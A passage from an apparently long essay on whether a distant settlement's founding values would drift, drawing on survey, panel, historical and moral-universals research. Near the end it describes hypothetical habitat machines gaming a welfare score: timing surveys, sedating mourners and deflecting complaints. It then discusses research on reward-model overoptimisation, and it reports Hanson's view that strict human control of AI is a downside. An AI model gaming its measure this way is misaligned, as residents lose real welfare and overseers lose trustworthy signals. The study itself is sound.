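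The same difference affects his claim that AI might help. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects much stronger selection among AI systems and emulations of human brains that learn their norms from a culture, as people do. Unless regulation prevents it, their owners could copy them faster than the economy grows, so their wages would fall to subsistence level and badly adapted groups would fail. Variety could rise or fall, because cheap communication would blend their cultures while the transition from biological people might create new ones. He sees no reason for their internal drift to differ much from human drift, relative to how fast everything else in their world changes. Overall, he thinks digital minds might fix the problem of cultural drift, and he counts that as a reason to prefer them.

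A reader asked whether poverty, disease and war would be easy to prevent in a virtual world. If so, much of the extra selection would disappear. If not, selection would favour whatever values led to the most copies, and that steady pressure could be worse for the founders than random drift.

Hanson also argues that strict human control would stop digital minds from forming their own cultures, so the values of people and machines would keep drifting together. He describes this as a neglected downside of AI safety. He thinks tying machines to people would make them share the human weakness for drift, whereas supporters of human presence want that tie for the sake of stability.

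### What has changed since 1981

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries some of the same questions since 1981. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses an analysis of 40 of these questions. It uses answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part more than once up to 2022. For each question, the analysis compares how far apart the countries' average answers were in successive waves of the survey.

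On the whole, values in different countries grew further apart. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Rich Western countries became more permissive, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about level. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

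These are the most extreme questions. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, but the standardised effect of time across all 40 was a modest 0.17. On the fastest-moving questions, most of the growth came in the earlier waves, and the spread then levelled off.

Several rich countries moved in the same direction at once, neighbouring countries' values became more alike even as regions diverged, and countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values. This doesn't look much like a set of independent random walks. Forty years is too short to rule out a random walk over millennia, but becoming rich or falling into poverty would probably push a settlement's values in some direction.

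The survey can't show how much of this change was drift, because that depends on what people in 1981 would have accepted on reflection, which no survey measures.

Hanson calls the results mildly good news, because the rest of the world has not followed the West and some variety survives. The same results are worrying for founders who plan several settlements. The values of countries linked by trade, television and air travel diverged within four decades, so settlements light years apart are very unlikely to stay alike.

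### Adults and generations

A population's values can change because adults change their minds or because older people die and younger people think differently. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to separate the two using data from the General Social Survey, which asked the same American adults the same questions three times over four years. They studied 183 measures of opinion and behaviour.

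Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two. If someone changed their mind between the first and second interviews, and the change lasted, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If the person just misread a question or was in an odd mood, the two earlier answers should predict it equally well. The weight on the second answer, which they call φ, is 0.5 when both answers are equally useful and approaches 1 when changes last. Most of their estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and they found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 measures.

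One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been noise, about 129 of the 257 people would have repeated their new answer the third time. In fact 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey count about 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample.

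That is probably an undercount, because the 129 expected by chance include some people who really changed their minds. If everyone with a real change repeated the new answer and everyone else split evenly, about 37 people, or 1.6%, had changed their minds. If that rate applied equally to everyone every two years, about four in ten people would make a lasting change at some point in 60 years of adult life. Many of those changes would cancel out in the population's average, because people would be moving in both directions.

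The method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, because the model absorbs it into a constant. Random mistakes in the answers push φ towards 0.5 too. The results are therefore better evidence that individual Americans rarely change position relative to one another than that the country's average views stay the same.

Longer studies have found more movement. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on panels that followed people for up to 36 years. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report that Lersch found some lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but that people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Their own analysis of 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries also found that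 adults change a little on most things, and that this explains only a small part of the differences between them. In the United States, college graduates changed less than other people.

Generational turnover is therefore one of the main ways values change. In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Young adults are also more open to change on some subjects. For example, Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in views on whether people can be trusted only among people aged 30 or under.

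Turnover can't explain all of the change, however. In the analysis of the World Values Survey, which scores approval of homosexuality from 0 to 1, Canada's average rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in about twenty years. If an adult life lasts 60 years, roughly a third of adults are replaced in that time. For replacement alone to raise the average by 0.25, the new adults would have to score 0.75 higher than the people who died, a gap of three-quarters of the scale. Many Canadians must therefore have changed their minds. Big public issues seem able to change the views of adults whose values are otherwise stable.

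This suggests that the values of a settlement's people would look more stable at first than they were. Founders who asked for news 30 years after the landing would mostly hear from the original crew, whose views would have changed little. The first real test of that stability would come when people born in the settlement outnumbered those who had chosen to go there.

### Attitudes that last for centuries

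Some attitudes survive many generations. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and attacked them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) used these attacks as a sign of medieval anti-Semitism and found that the pogroms reliably predicted where Germans attacked Jews in the 1920s, voted for the Nazi Party and attacked synagogues. The pattern was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

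The finding concerns differences between towns, so it would hold even if every town had become much more or much less hostile, as long as their order stayed roughly the same. It also allows for a good deal of drift within each town. Suppose the towns' attitudes in 1350 had a spread of 1, and each town then went on its own random walk with a step of 1 per century. After six centuries, the towns' starting and final positions would still have a correlation of 0.38, which researchers could easily detect with enough towns.

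Persistence of this kind also doesn't guarantee that good values last, and a settlement could pass on its founders' prejudices as faithfully as their ideals. A settlement around another star would have almost no immigration and little trade in goods with other societies, so in that respect it would be more like the isolated towns than the commercial ones.

*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) offers a model of why some populations hold on to tradition. Each person in the model chooses between two actions, and the environment determines which is better. The right choice gives a payoff of β and the wrong one gives −β. Some people work out the right action for themselves, which reduces their payoff by κ, an amount smaller than β. Traditionalists avoid this reduction by copying a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, there is a probability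 Δ that a shock redraws the environment at random, after which copied knowledge may be out of date.

Tradition works well while enough other people are checking what the world is like. When almost everyone copies, mistakes survive and copying stops paying. The two groups do equally well when the share of traditionalists is

x = (κ − βΔ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

If working out what to do uses up half the benefit of the right choice (β = 1, κ = 0.5), about 95% of people follow tradition when the chance of a shock is 5% per generation. That share falls to 75% when the chance is 20%, to a third at 40%, and to zero at 50%.

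A sealed habitat whose crops, air and machines stayed the same for centuries would favour tradition, but a settlement where machines transformed work and family life in every generation would not, because grandparents' advice would keep going out of date. Tradition in this model slows change in values but doesn't limit how far they can eventually move, because people copy their parents' generation and nothing draws them back to the values of the first one.

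To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn estimated how much temperatures varied from one 20-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900 in the places where people's ancestors lived. They compared this with how important people in 75 countries now say tradition is to them, on a scale from 1 to 6. A one-standard-deviation increase in past instability was associated with a score 0.20 points lower, about 36% of the standard deviation between countries. Within the United States, children of immigrants whose ancestors had lived in unstable climates were less likely to speak the ancestral language at home or to marry within their group. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada whose ancestors had lived in such climates were also less likely to speak their traditional language.

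Other economists have disputed part of this evidence. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, a replication that shares the original's main title, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) found major discrepancies between the article's description of its individual-level analyses and the computer code. When they corrected the code to match the text, the effect was almost always smaller and not statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn (2024) replied in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* that all their published tables are correct and that the critics had used more restricted samples. A correction to the original article has since dealt with some of the problems. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, the published version of the replication, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) say that several remain and affect many observations.

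The replication did not target the comparison between countries, but that comparison is weaker evidence because countries differ in many ways besides the climate their people's ancestors lived in. Comparing people who live in the same place guards against that problem, but those results are in dispute. The model's logic is still plausible, though the size of the effect is too uncertain to use in planning a settlement.

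### Small, separate communities

Small communities founded for a purpose are a better guide than nations to how values might change among a few thousand people cut off from everyone else. One example is the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel, the first of which dates from 1910. Members owned nearly everything in common and took equal shares whatever work they did. The founders designed an upbringing to produce people who wanted to live this way, and the young slept in children's houses, apart from their parents. Within a few generations, most of the founders' successors chose to live differently. Many kibbutzim began to pay people according to their jobs after a debt crisis in the 1980s, and by the 2010s most of them did. They had also closed the children's houses.

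The economist Ran Abramitzky found that the kibbutz members who could earn the most elsewhere were the most likely to leave. He also found that richer kibbutzim, whose members gave up more by leaving, kept more of their equality. Conviction helped, but better wages in the nearest city still attracted members.

The Hutterites, a Christian group that began in central Europe in the sixteenth century, also hold property in common. Several hundred of them set up communal colonies in North America in the 1870s, and their descendants, who number around 50,000, still share their goods. They teach their children in the colony, and when a colony grows to about 150 people it splits in two. Before emigrating, they had given up common ownership in Russia in 1819 and revived it about forty years later. The practice had remained part of the teaching in their scripture and inherited sermons, so they had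 something to return to, which makes this one of the few human cases that resembles an anchor more than a brake.

The Amish, who come from a related tradition, allow private property but restrict dress, schooling and technology. They baptise people only as young adults, and most of those who grow up Amish choose to join. Those who don't join usually leave, which may explain much of the community's stability. Suppose a fifth of those raised to accept a central rule reject it in each generation. If they leave, everyone who remains still accepts the rule. If they stay, have families of the usual size and pass their rejection on to all their descendants, only 33% of the community will accept the rule after five generations.

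People couldn't leave a settlement around another star. Skilled members couldn't move away for higher wages, so one of the pressures that changed the kibbutzim would be missing. But dissenters would also stay, vote and raise children. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, because no long-lived human community has been closed to both arrivals and departures.

The Hutterites and Amish also attract attention because they lasted. Many other communes broke up or blended into their surroundings, and a fair estimate of how often founders' values survive must include them. Giuliano and Nunn mention one such case. English Puritans settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century. They soon abandoned their traditional values for the profits of large-scale slavery and privateering, so distance from home was not enough to preserve those values. Giuliano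 and Nunn also cite the village of Peri on the island of Manus and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which took up European customs within a generation of contact.

The political scientist Louis Hartz argued in *The Founding of New Societies* (1964) that settlers carry with them only a fragment of the home country's range of opinion. Europe's liberals, for example, had to argue with aristocrats and later with socialists, and these arguments kept changing the views of all sides. In a colony founded mostly by liberals, the opponents had stayed behind, so the colony's outlook stopped changing and people there came to see it as common sense. Hartz described the United States as a liberal fragment and French Canada as a feudal one.

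Hartz's critics replied that the fragments were never so pure. Gad Horowitz argued that English Canada also had conservative and socialist traditions. Rogers Smith argued that Americans had always held beliefs in racial and sexual hierarchy alongside liberal beliefs, and that the conflict between them produced much of the country's history. Providence Island is also hard for Hartz to explain, since a colony of Puritans should have been an unusually pure fragment.

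If Hartz is even partly right, the choice of crew matters a great deal. A crew selected for agreement would have few dissenters, so its values might stay the same for a long time, but few of its members would be able to notice a mistake they all shared. A mixed crew would argue more, and its values would probably change more.

The communities that kept their values longest had a religious reason for their rules, raised their children among believers and limited contact with outsiders. Hutterite and Amish children could still see how other people lived, but joining them meant giving up a great deal. People whose values collapsed had usually faced a profitable alternative or a powerful newcomer. Advanced machines could supply such an alternative from inside a settlement. If they offered every household more comfort in return for dropping an inconvenient rule, the settlers might be in much the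 same position as the Puritans of Providence Island.

### Communities that shield their beliefs with AI

AI could also help a community keep its beliefs for much longer than any has so far. Parents who want to raise children within a strict faith now have to check books and films, find suitable teachers and live near like-minded families. Their children may later struggle to find work because they lack the usual qualifications and contacts. An AI system could write thousands of good novels that fit the faith, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child received. If machines also did most of the work, a child who left school without ordinary qualifications would be at very little disadvantage.

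Some people who write about AI fear that religious groups could use it to preserve their beliefs for a thousand years. A pastor, for example, might ask an AI system how his congregation could keep its faith, and the advice might work. Optimists answer that people who thought carefully would rather correct their beliefs than protect them. Pessimists reply that most people care more about a belief central to their identity than about following the evidence in general, and that if one AI system told them their religion was mistaken, they would switch to another that agreed with them. Nobody has tested either prediction over a lifetime, let alone over centuries.

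A shielded community would satisfy the stability premise very well on paper, but machines would be keeping its values stable. If the system that chose the children's books changed a little with each update, the children's beliefs would change with it, and the adults it had taught would see nothing wrong. Like children raised by a seed ship, they couldn't serve as an independent check. A community shielded well enough would also be close to lock-in, since its members would never encounter facts that might give them good reason to change.

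### Longer lives

If values change mainly because generations replace one another, longer lifespans should slow the change. The size of this effect depends on what young people are reacting to.

Suppose that people's values settle at 20 and stay fixed until death, and that each year's new adults differ from the average adult of the time by d units, always in the same direction. The average then moves at a speed of

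r = d / ā

where ā is the number of years that have passed, on average, since adults' values settled. In a stable population where everyone lives to 80, ā is 30. If everyone lives to 1,000, it is 490. The table shows how far the average would move in a century if d is 10.

| Everyone lives to | Stable population | Population growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 33 units | 41 units |
| 200 | 11 units | 22 units |
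| 1,000 | 2 units | 20 units |

Long lives greatly slow value change in a stable population, but much less in a growing one, because the young soon outnumber the old. The people of a new settlement would probably want it to grow. At 2% a year, 3,000 people would become 3 billion in about 700 years. Growth would therefore have to slow eventually, but it could last through the centuries when the settlement's institutions were forming.

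The calculation assumes that the young depart from their elders' views, but they might instead respond to changes in the world, such as a new technology that makes an old rule pointless. If such changes move each year's new adults one step further along the same path, the population's average values change as fast as those of the young. Longer lives make the average lag further behind but don't slow it down. In a stable population of people who live to 1,000, the average adult's values would have settled 490 years earlier, and the young would be governed by a majority that grew up under different conditions.

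Small changes within adult life would also have more time to add up. Lersch's figure of 0.07 standard deviations per decade comes to about 0.4 over 60 adult years if every change goes in the same direction. Over 980 years it comes to 6.9, which would take a person far outside the range of opinion they grew up with. If each decade's change took a random direction, the net change over 980 years would typically be about 0.7. No panel study has followed anyone for more than a few decades, so nobody knows which figure is closer, or whether a person of 500 would be as settled as a person of 50.

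If people lived very long lives, a settlement's founders would still be alive centuries later, which has never happened in any human community. They could explain what they had meant by a rule and object when the machines reinterpreted it. But they would have changed too, along with their memories of what they once believed, so it would help to have them write down their beliefs before they left.

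## What human bodies keep constant

Someone who accepts that cultures drift can still defend the stability premise by arguing that they drift within limits. The Hutterites and the Puritans of Providence Island lived very differently, but both had to eat, avoid injury, raise infants and bury their dead. These are embodied concerns, things that matter to a creature because it has a body. Genes usually change much more slowly than customs, so a settlement's people might have the same embodied concerns long after their laws, religion and language had changed beyond recognition.

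In the random-walk model, a limit differs from a brake or an anchor in that its effect appears mainly over long periods. If human values wander as fast as unattended machines' values (σ = 1) but can't go more than 10 units from the founders' values in either direction, their spread after ten centuries is about 3.2 units with or without the limit. After 1,000 centuries, it is 5.8 units with the limit and 31.6 without it. If machines follow these people with a pull of 0.1 per century, the machines' spread levels off at about 5.9 units.

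Inside the limit, however, nothing draws values back to where they started. Eventually they are equally likely to be anywhere within it, including right at the edge. Such a limit could keep a settlement recognisably human, but the founders might still dislike many of the values it allows.

### Shared questions

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, finds a basis for such limits in Aristotle, who introduces each virtue by naming a part of life in which everybody has to act somehow. Everybody faces danger and death, for example, and courage is the name for handling that fear well, whatever that turns out to involve. Greeks once thought it involved brandishing swords, and later Greeks thought it was more about the good of the community. On this view they were giving different answers to the same question, just as people who blame Zeus and people who study electricity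 give different explanations of thunder.

Nussbaum argues that human experiences overlap a good deal across cultures. Her list of common features includes mortality, the body's needs, pain, helpless infancy and the need for company. She largely accepts that culture shapes even hunger and desire. For example, the Epicureans noticed that people learn to crave luxurious meat and fish, and the ancient Greeks didn't treat the sex of a person's partner as morally important.

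Nussbaum also accepts that a shared question can have several good answers. Debate might eliminate the bad ones and leave a small number. The founders of a settlement would want much more than this, since debate might eliminate their own answers. Aristotle thought that people seek the good, not the ways of their ancestors, and that laws should change when people learn better. Nussbaum also writes that any human being might have belonged to any culture. If so, a human body is compatible with every culture that has ever existed, and any limit it sets on values allows at least that much variation.

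Nussbaum counted Alasdair MacIntyre among the philosophers who tied the virtues to local norms. Twelve years later, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre argued that ethics can't be independent of biology. Everyone is helpless as an infant, and most people become dependent again when ill, injured or old. Nobody learns to think independently without years of care from people who may never get an equal return. Communities therefore need virtues of giving and receiving, including a readiness to give according to need. His argument assumes that people provide the care. If robots nursed a settler from birth to death, she would owe her neighbours much less, even though she would be as dependent as a medieval peasant.

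In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many of their activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless. He concludes that people's present concerns depend more than they realise on others living after them. He also argues that people who never died would not value things as mortals do, because they would have no stages of life, little to fear and no need to choose how to spend limited time. He notes that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. This gives the founders a reason to care what later generations value, but it doesn't give those generations a reason to agree with them.

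### Moral rules found in many societies

If bodies or common circumstances also limit the answers, some moral rules should appear nearly everywhere. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this for seven kinds of behaviour. They propose that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so people everywhere should approve of the behaviour that solves them. They collected 3,460 paragraphs from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies that earlier researchers had chosen to represent the world's regions. Two of the authors coded all the paragraphs, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis coded those with relevant material.

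The study found 962 moral judgments of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk people in the Pacific, who admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies. It used a program to count words such as "clan", "gallant" and "ownership" in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found the value.

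| Behaviour | Hand-coded, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the word count adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

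The low figures probably reflect gaps in the records, because Curry and colleagues found more of the values in societies that anthropologists had described at greater length. But the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence for some values than for others. They found approval of fair division in only nine societies. Even if those nine are a random sample, up to 28% of societies could disapprove of it, at 95% confidence. For property, with 54 societies, the figure is about 5%. The coding rules also favoured the theory somewhat, since the mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval.

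The word count is much weaker evidence. Alfano and colleagues report that it agreed with the hand-coding about 80% of the time. But so few paragraphs mentioned family values that a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about them 94% of the time. The word count flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, and only 110 of them contained any. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this over-counting. The results are more useful for comparing regions, which differed only slightly. When they read some of the paragraphs themselves, they also found apparent exceptions. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and some Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal.

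Even if the evidence for these seven values were perfect, the values would still allow slavery and cruelty. Curry and colleagues define respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and they mention that in some societies people could own each other. Respect for property might then require someone to return a runaway slave. Their examples of helping family include avenging a relative's death. In reply to critics, they add that their theory predicts people will see some harm done in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. A settlement could therefore honour all seven values while half its people enslaved the other half. Nussbaum thinks people can learn that slavery is wrong by reflecting on the experience of different cultures, but the people of the settlement would have to do that reflecting and act on it.

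Values can also drift when their order of importance changes. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, but they couldn't measure this. In a comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from China. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness when it conflicted with their father's wishes. A settlement could keep all seven values and still become a place its founders would hate, because seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways.

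Judgments about harm seem to have a common form as well. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* found that Russian and Western participants both thought harm was worse when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect, when it came from an action rather than an omission, and when it involved physical contact. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. People in all the countries showed the same general pattern of preferences, but its strength varied a lot. People were less willing to approve of the sacrifice in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. A few thousand people living around another star would have fewer chances to change their relationships than almost anyone in that survey.

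Circumstances, as well as bodies, seem to shape what people value. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust, helpfulness and concern for people in general were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. Enke has some evidence that markets caused part of the difference, but he calls it tentative. A settlement with no trading partners within light years might lose some of that concern for strangers even if its people's bodies stayed the same.

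### Changing the body, the circumstances or the upbringing

One way to find out what the body contributes is to imagine a settlement in which a single feature of human life is different.

Suppose the people in a settlement of 3,000 stop ageing but can still die. If one person in 2,000 has a fatal accident each year, people live for 2,000 years on average, and the settlement has one or two funerals a year, compared with about 38 if people lived for 80 years. It would also need only one or two births a year to keep its population steady, so it would have about 27 children under 18 instead of 675. Death would still matter, perhaps even more, because an accident could deprive someone of two thousand years of life. But most adults would rarely see a young child or a dying person. Nussbaum thinks an immortal being's values would be too different from ours for us to count it as part of the same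 search for a good life. People who can die in accidents are a milder case, but they would still have little use for many customs about retirement, inheritance and lifelong marriage, however carefully their parents taught them, mainly because their bodies had changed.

People who could switch off pain would still have bodies that burn and bleed. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly as children, so sensible settlers would probably leave the switch on in a workshop and turn it off in hospital. Their bodies would still determine what damages them, but they would learn from their upbringing when using the switch was cowardly, kind or merely convenient. Some old values would lose their point. Curry and colleagues count withstanding pain as a form of bravery, but doing so would show very little bravery if anyone could stop the pain at will. It would also matter a great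 deal who controlled the switch, since a government that could turn people's pain back on could use it as a terrible punishment.

Residents who never experience scarcity would have ordinary bodies, but hunger might be as remote to them as smallpox is to people today. Nussbaum considers a similar case in Karl Marx's view that communism would remove the need for virtues such as justice. Aristotle had objected that people without private property can't be generous. A Marxist could answer that generosity is then only a remedy for a bad arrangement. Nussbaum replies that removing one limit usually introduces another. In the settlement, machines could supply unlimited food and housing, but only one house can have the best view, and a parent with four children still has only one evening to divide among them. People would argue about fair shares of status and attention rather than food.

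Curry and colleagues expect people to give less weight to a value when they don't face the problem it solves, although their study couldn't test this. If they are right, comfort would change the residents' values without changing their bodies. But concern about food could return, because their bodies would still need it. If the farms failed after 500 years of plenty, everyone would be hungry by the next day. They would have to invent rules for rationing, because no one alive would ever have needed any.

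Children raised from embryos by machines are the hardest case, since they would have human bodies but no inherited human culture. The Stoics thought babies learn to regard pain as bad because adults rush to comfort them when they cry. If so, a machine nursery that ignored crying could produce adults who didn't mind pain. Nussbaum finds this very implausible, and Romania's orphanages under communism support her, because the infants there needed affection without being taught to. Staff fed and clothed them but gave them little individual attention. Many later had serious difficulties with learning and relationships, and those who moved to families early generally recovered better.

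Children can also create some culture themselves. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils had no common sign language. They developed one, and younger pupils made it more systematic.

An experiment with birds is even closer to the idea of an anchor. Olga Fehér and colleagues (2009) started a colony with a zebra finch that sang abnormally because it had grown up without hearing adult song. Young birds copied its song with slight changes, and within three or four generations the colony's song was close to that of wild finches. The birds' inherited tendencies had brought back a kind of song that none of them could remember. If some human values work the same way, a settlement could recover them even after losing all its records. Affection for one's children and anger at cheats seem plausible candidates, but nobody has shown that any moral rule returns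 like this. A founders' rule about voting or family size almost certainly would not. These children would be born with their bodily needs, but nearly everything else the founders cared about would have to come from their upbringing, which machines would control.

### When people can edit themselves

These cases leave most of human nature alone, but people with advanced AI might be able to change nearly all of it. The essay that compared an obedient AI to a car steered by a weather-vane uses this possibility to argue against relying on human nature. Its author divides human values into a genetic part, which almost everyone shares, and a cultural part, which varies. At present the genetic part pulls people back when their culture strays too far. AI could weaken this pull by helping to design brain implants, heritable genetic changes, and drugs that turn any drive up or down, much as Ozempic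 turns down appetite.

Suppose people decide to change what they want. An AI whose goals match theirs helps them do it, then updates its goals to match what they now want. They may then choose another change, and the AI helps again. It can't hold their values steady because its goals change with theirs. The author imagines a fashion for blue cheese, during which people who find it smelly have their genes edited so that they love it, and their children inherit the taste. An ordinary fashion would fade, but this taste would last for generations unless somebody edited it out.

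A reader objected that people have no wish to change what they ultimately want. Someone who takes Ozempic, in this view, is only reducing their appetite for the sake of health or looks, which they still value. The author answered that many religious people do want to want different things. The objection has some merit, because most edits would probably begin as a means to a familiar end. But an edit can remove more than people intended. Parents who wanted their children to be less anxious might find that the children also cared less about danger to other people.

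Some edits would be hard to reverse because they would remove the wish to reverse them. People who had never feared death might see no reason to give their children that fear. If a tenth of the families with the fear removed it in each generation, and none restored it, only 12% of families would still have it after 20 generations, or about 500 years. Natural selection is usually much slower. The ability to digest milk as an adult greatly helped some herding peoples, but it took thousands of years to become common among them.

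The author allows that people might correct a few faults in human nature and then stop, but guesses that the chance of losing everything recognisably human is roughly 50%. The author would worry less if many settlements were changing in different directions, because some might keep what others lost, but suspects that people will learn to edit themselves long before they reach many stars. Even if there were such variety, it would be little comfort to the founders of a single settlement.

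The body could still be a useful check on what people say they want. Nussbaum recommends starting from bodily needs instead of stated desires, because people who have gone without something for long enough may stop wanting it. The same check would work on people whose feelings have been engineered. Someone engineered never to feel hunger will still starve without food, and a doctor can measure that whatever the patient says. The check fails only when the engineering changes the needs as well as the feelings.

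A settlement could also ban inherited edits. That might keep human nature much as it was, but only while people continued to support the ban. The argument for human stability assumed that the body limits what culture can do. Once people can edit their genes, the body's own stability depends on culture, and everyone may want editing eight centuries after the founders banned it.

### Understanding hunger and caring about it

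If the settlers' concerns can change, the founders might ask machines to look after the original concerns. Those machines would have to understand hunger and pain without feeling either. According to Nussbaum, Aristotle thought the experiences behind a word could belong to other members of the community that uses it. A machine that learned from human speech and writing could therefore mean hunger when it used the word, and it might predict hungry people's behavior better than they can.

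Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) found that a small group of people who can't feel pain recognised it in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. When they watched injuries without seeing a face or hearing a cry, they tended to underrate the pain, especially if they were less empathetic. A machine that relied on complaints might likewise respond well to settlers who cried out and badly to those who suffered quietly. Better medical sensors might solve that problem without making the machine feel pain.

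Caring about a concern doesn't seem to require having it. Men campaign for safer childbirth, and vets treat animals whose illnesses they could never catch. A defender of embodiment can answer that all these people have bodies and can reason from their own suffering to that of others. Even people who never feel pain know hunger and grief. Nobody has yet shown that a mind with no bodily concerns could care about them in the same sense. For the settlers, though, being fed reliably might matter more than whether the machines felt anything.

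The main advantage of human bodies is that each generation is born with the same basic concerns, such as hunger. A machine will keep feeding people only as long as its goals survive copying, retraining and competition with other machines. But hunger makes people attend to their own needs first. Slaveholders felt hunger and pain all their lives, and many of them still starved and whipped the people they owned.

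## Whether people would notice and correct machine drift

People who feel hunger and pain as their ancestors did could still overlook what the machines around them were doing. To act as a reference, they would have to notice a change, understand it, judge it wrong, and object while it could still be reversed. Suppose the machines that run a settlement's hospital gradually cut the hours that dying patients spend with their families. A nurse might assume the cause was a busy month. She might trace the cut to the scheduling system but decide that it was justified. Or she might complain only after builders had turned the family rooms into storage.

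If people manage each of these steps nine times out of ten, they catch about 66% of harmful changes. If they understand only one change in ten but still manage the other steps nine times out of ten, they catch about 7%. Slow changes give them more chances, and with a fresh 7% chance each year, they would catch more than 97% within 50 years. But that chance would probably fall over time, because a nurse who has worked under the new visiting hours for ten years may think of them as normal.

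### Goodhart's law and the welfare score

Founders couldn't list everything that makes a life go well, so they would probably give the machines something to measure. Suppose the machines in a habitat of 3,000 people maximise a welfare score based on hours of sleep, days of illness, reported mood and the number of complaints. In the early years they raise the score by improving people's lives. They quieten noisy fans, open a second clinic and grow better food. Once the easy improvements run out, the machines find other ways to keep the score rising, even as life gets worse. They send out the mood survey just after the weekly feast, offer sedatives to anyone in mourning, and pass complaints to a chatbot that sounds sympathetic but changes nothing.

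The machines' goal has not drifted in this example of excessive optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the usual wording of the principle behind it, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They also measured the effect in language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Because human choices are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. At first the gold score rose too, but after a certain point it fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

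In one version, the language model wrote many answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score from the small model. The gold score then followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is how far the selection has moved the output from where it started (the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at d = 5 and the whole gain is gone at d = 10. Reinforcement learning produced a different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

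Random error in the score would not explain the fall. Suppose the habitat's score is true welfare plus independent noise, and both follow normal curves with the same spread. A plan that scores ten points above average is then, on average, five points better for people, so a higher score still means a better life, though the residents get half the improvement they expected. Welfare falls only if the search for high scores leads to plans that the score badly overrates, such as sedating the bereaved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in AI training. Strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training, and the scores for those outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

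Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same problem elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to training methods that do without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of human feedback. Leaving constants aside, the achievable gain grows as

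√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the amount of optimization, equal to d² in the earlier notation. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted very well. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm.

Because of the logarithm, a small settlement would struggle to increase the largest possible gain. To double it, people would have to raise M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. If all 3,000 residents made 100 comparisons a day, reaching a trillion would take about 9,000 years.

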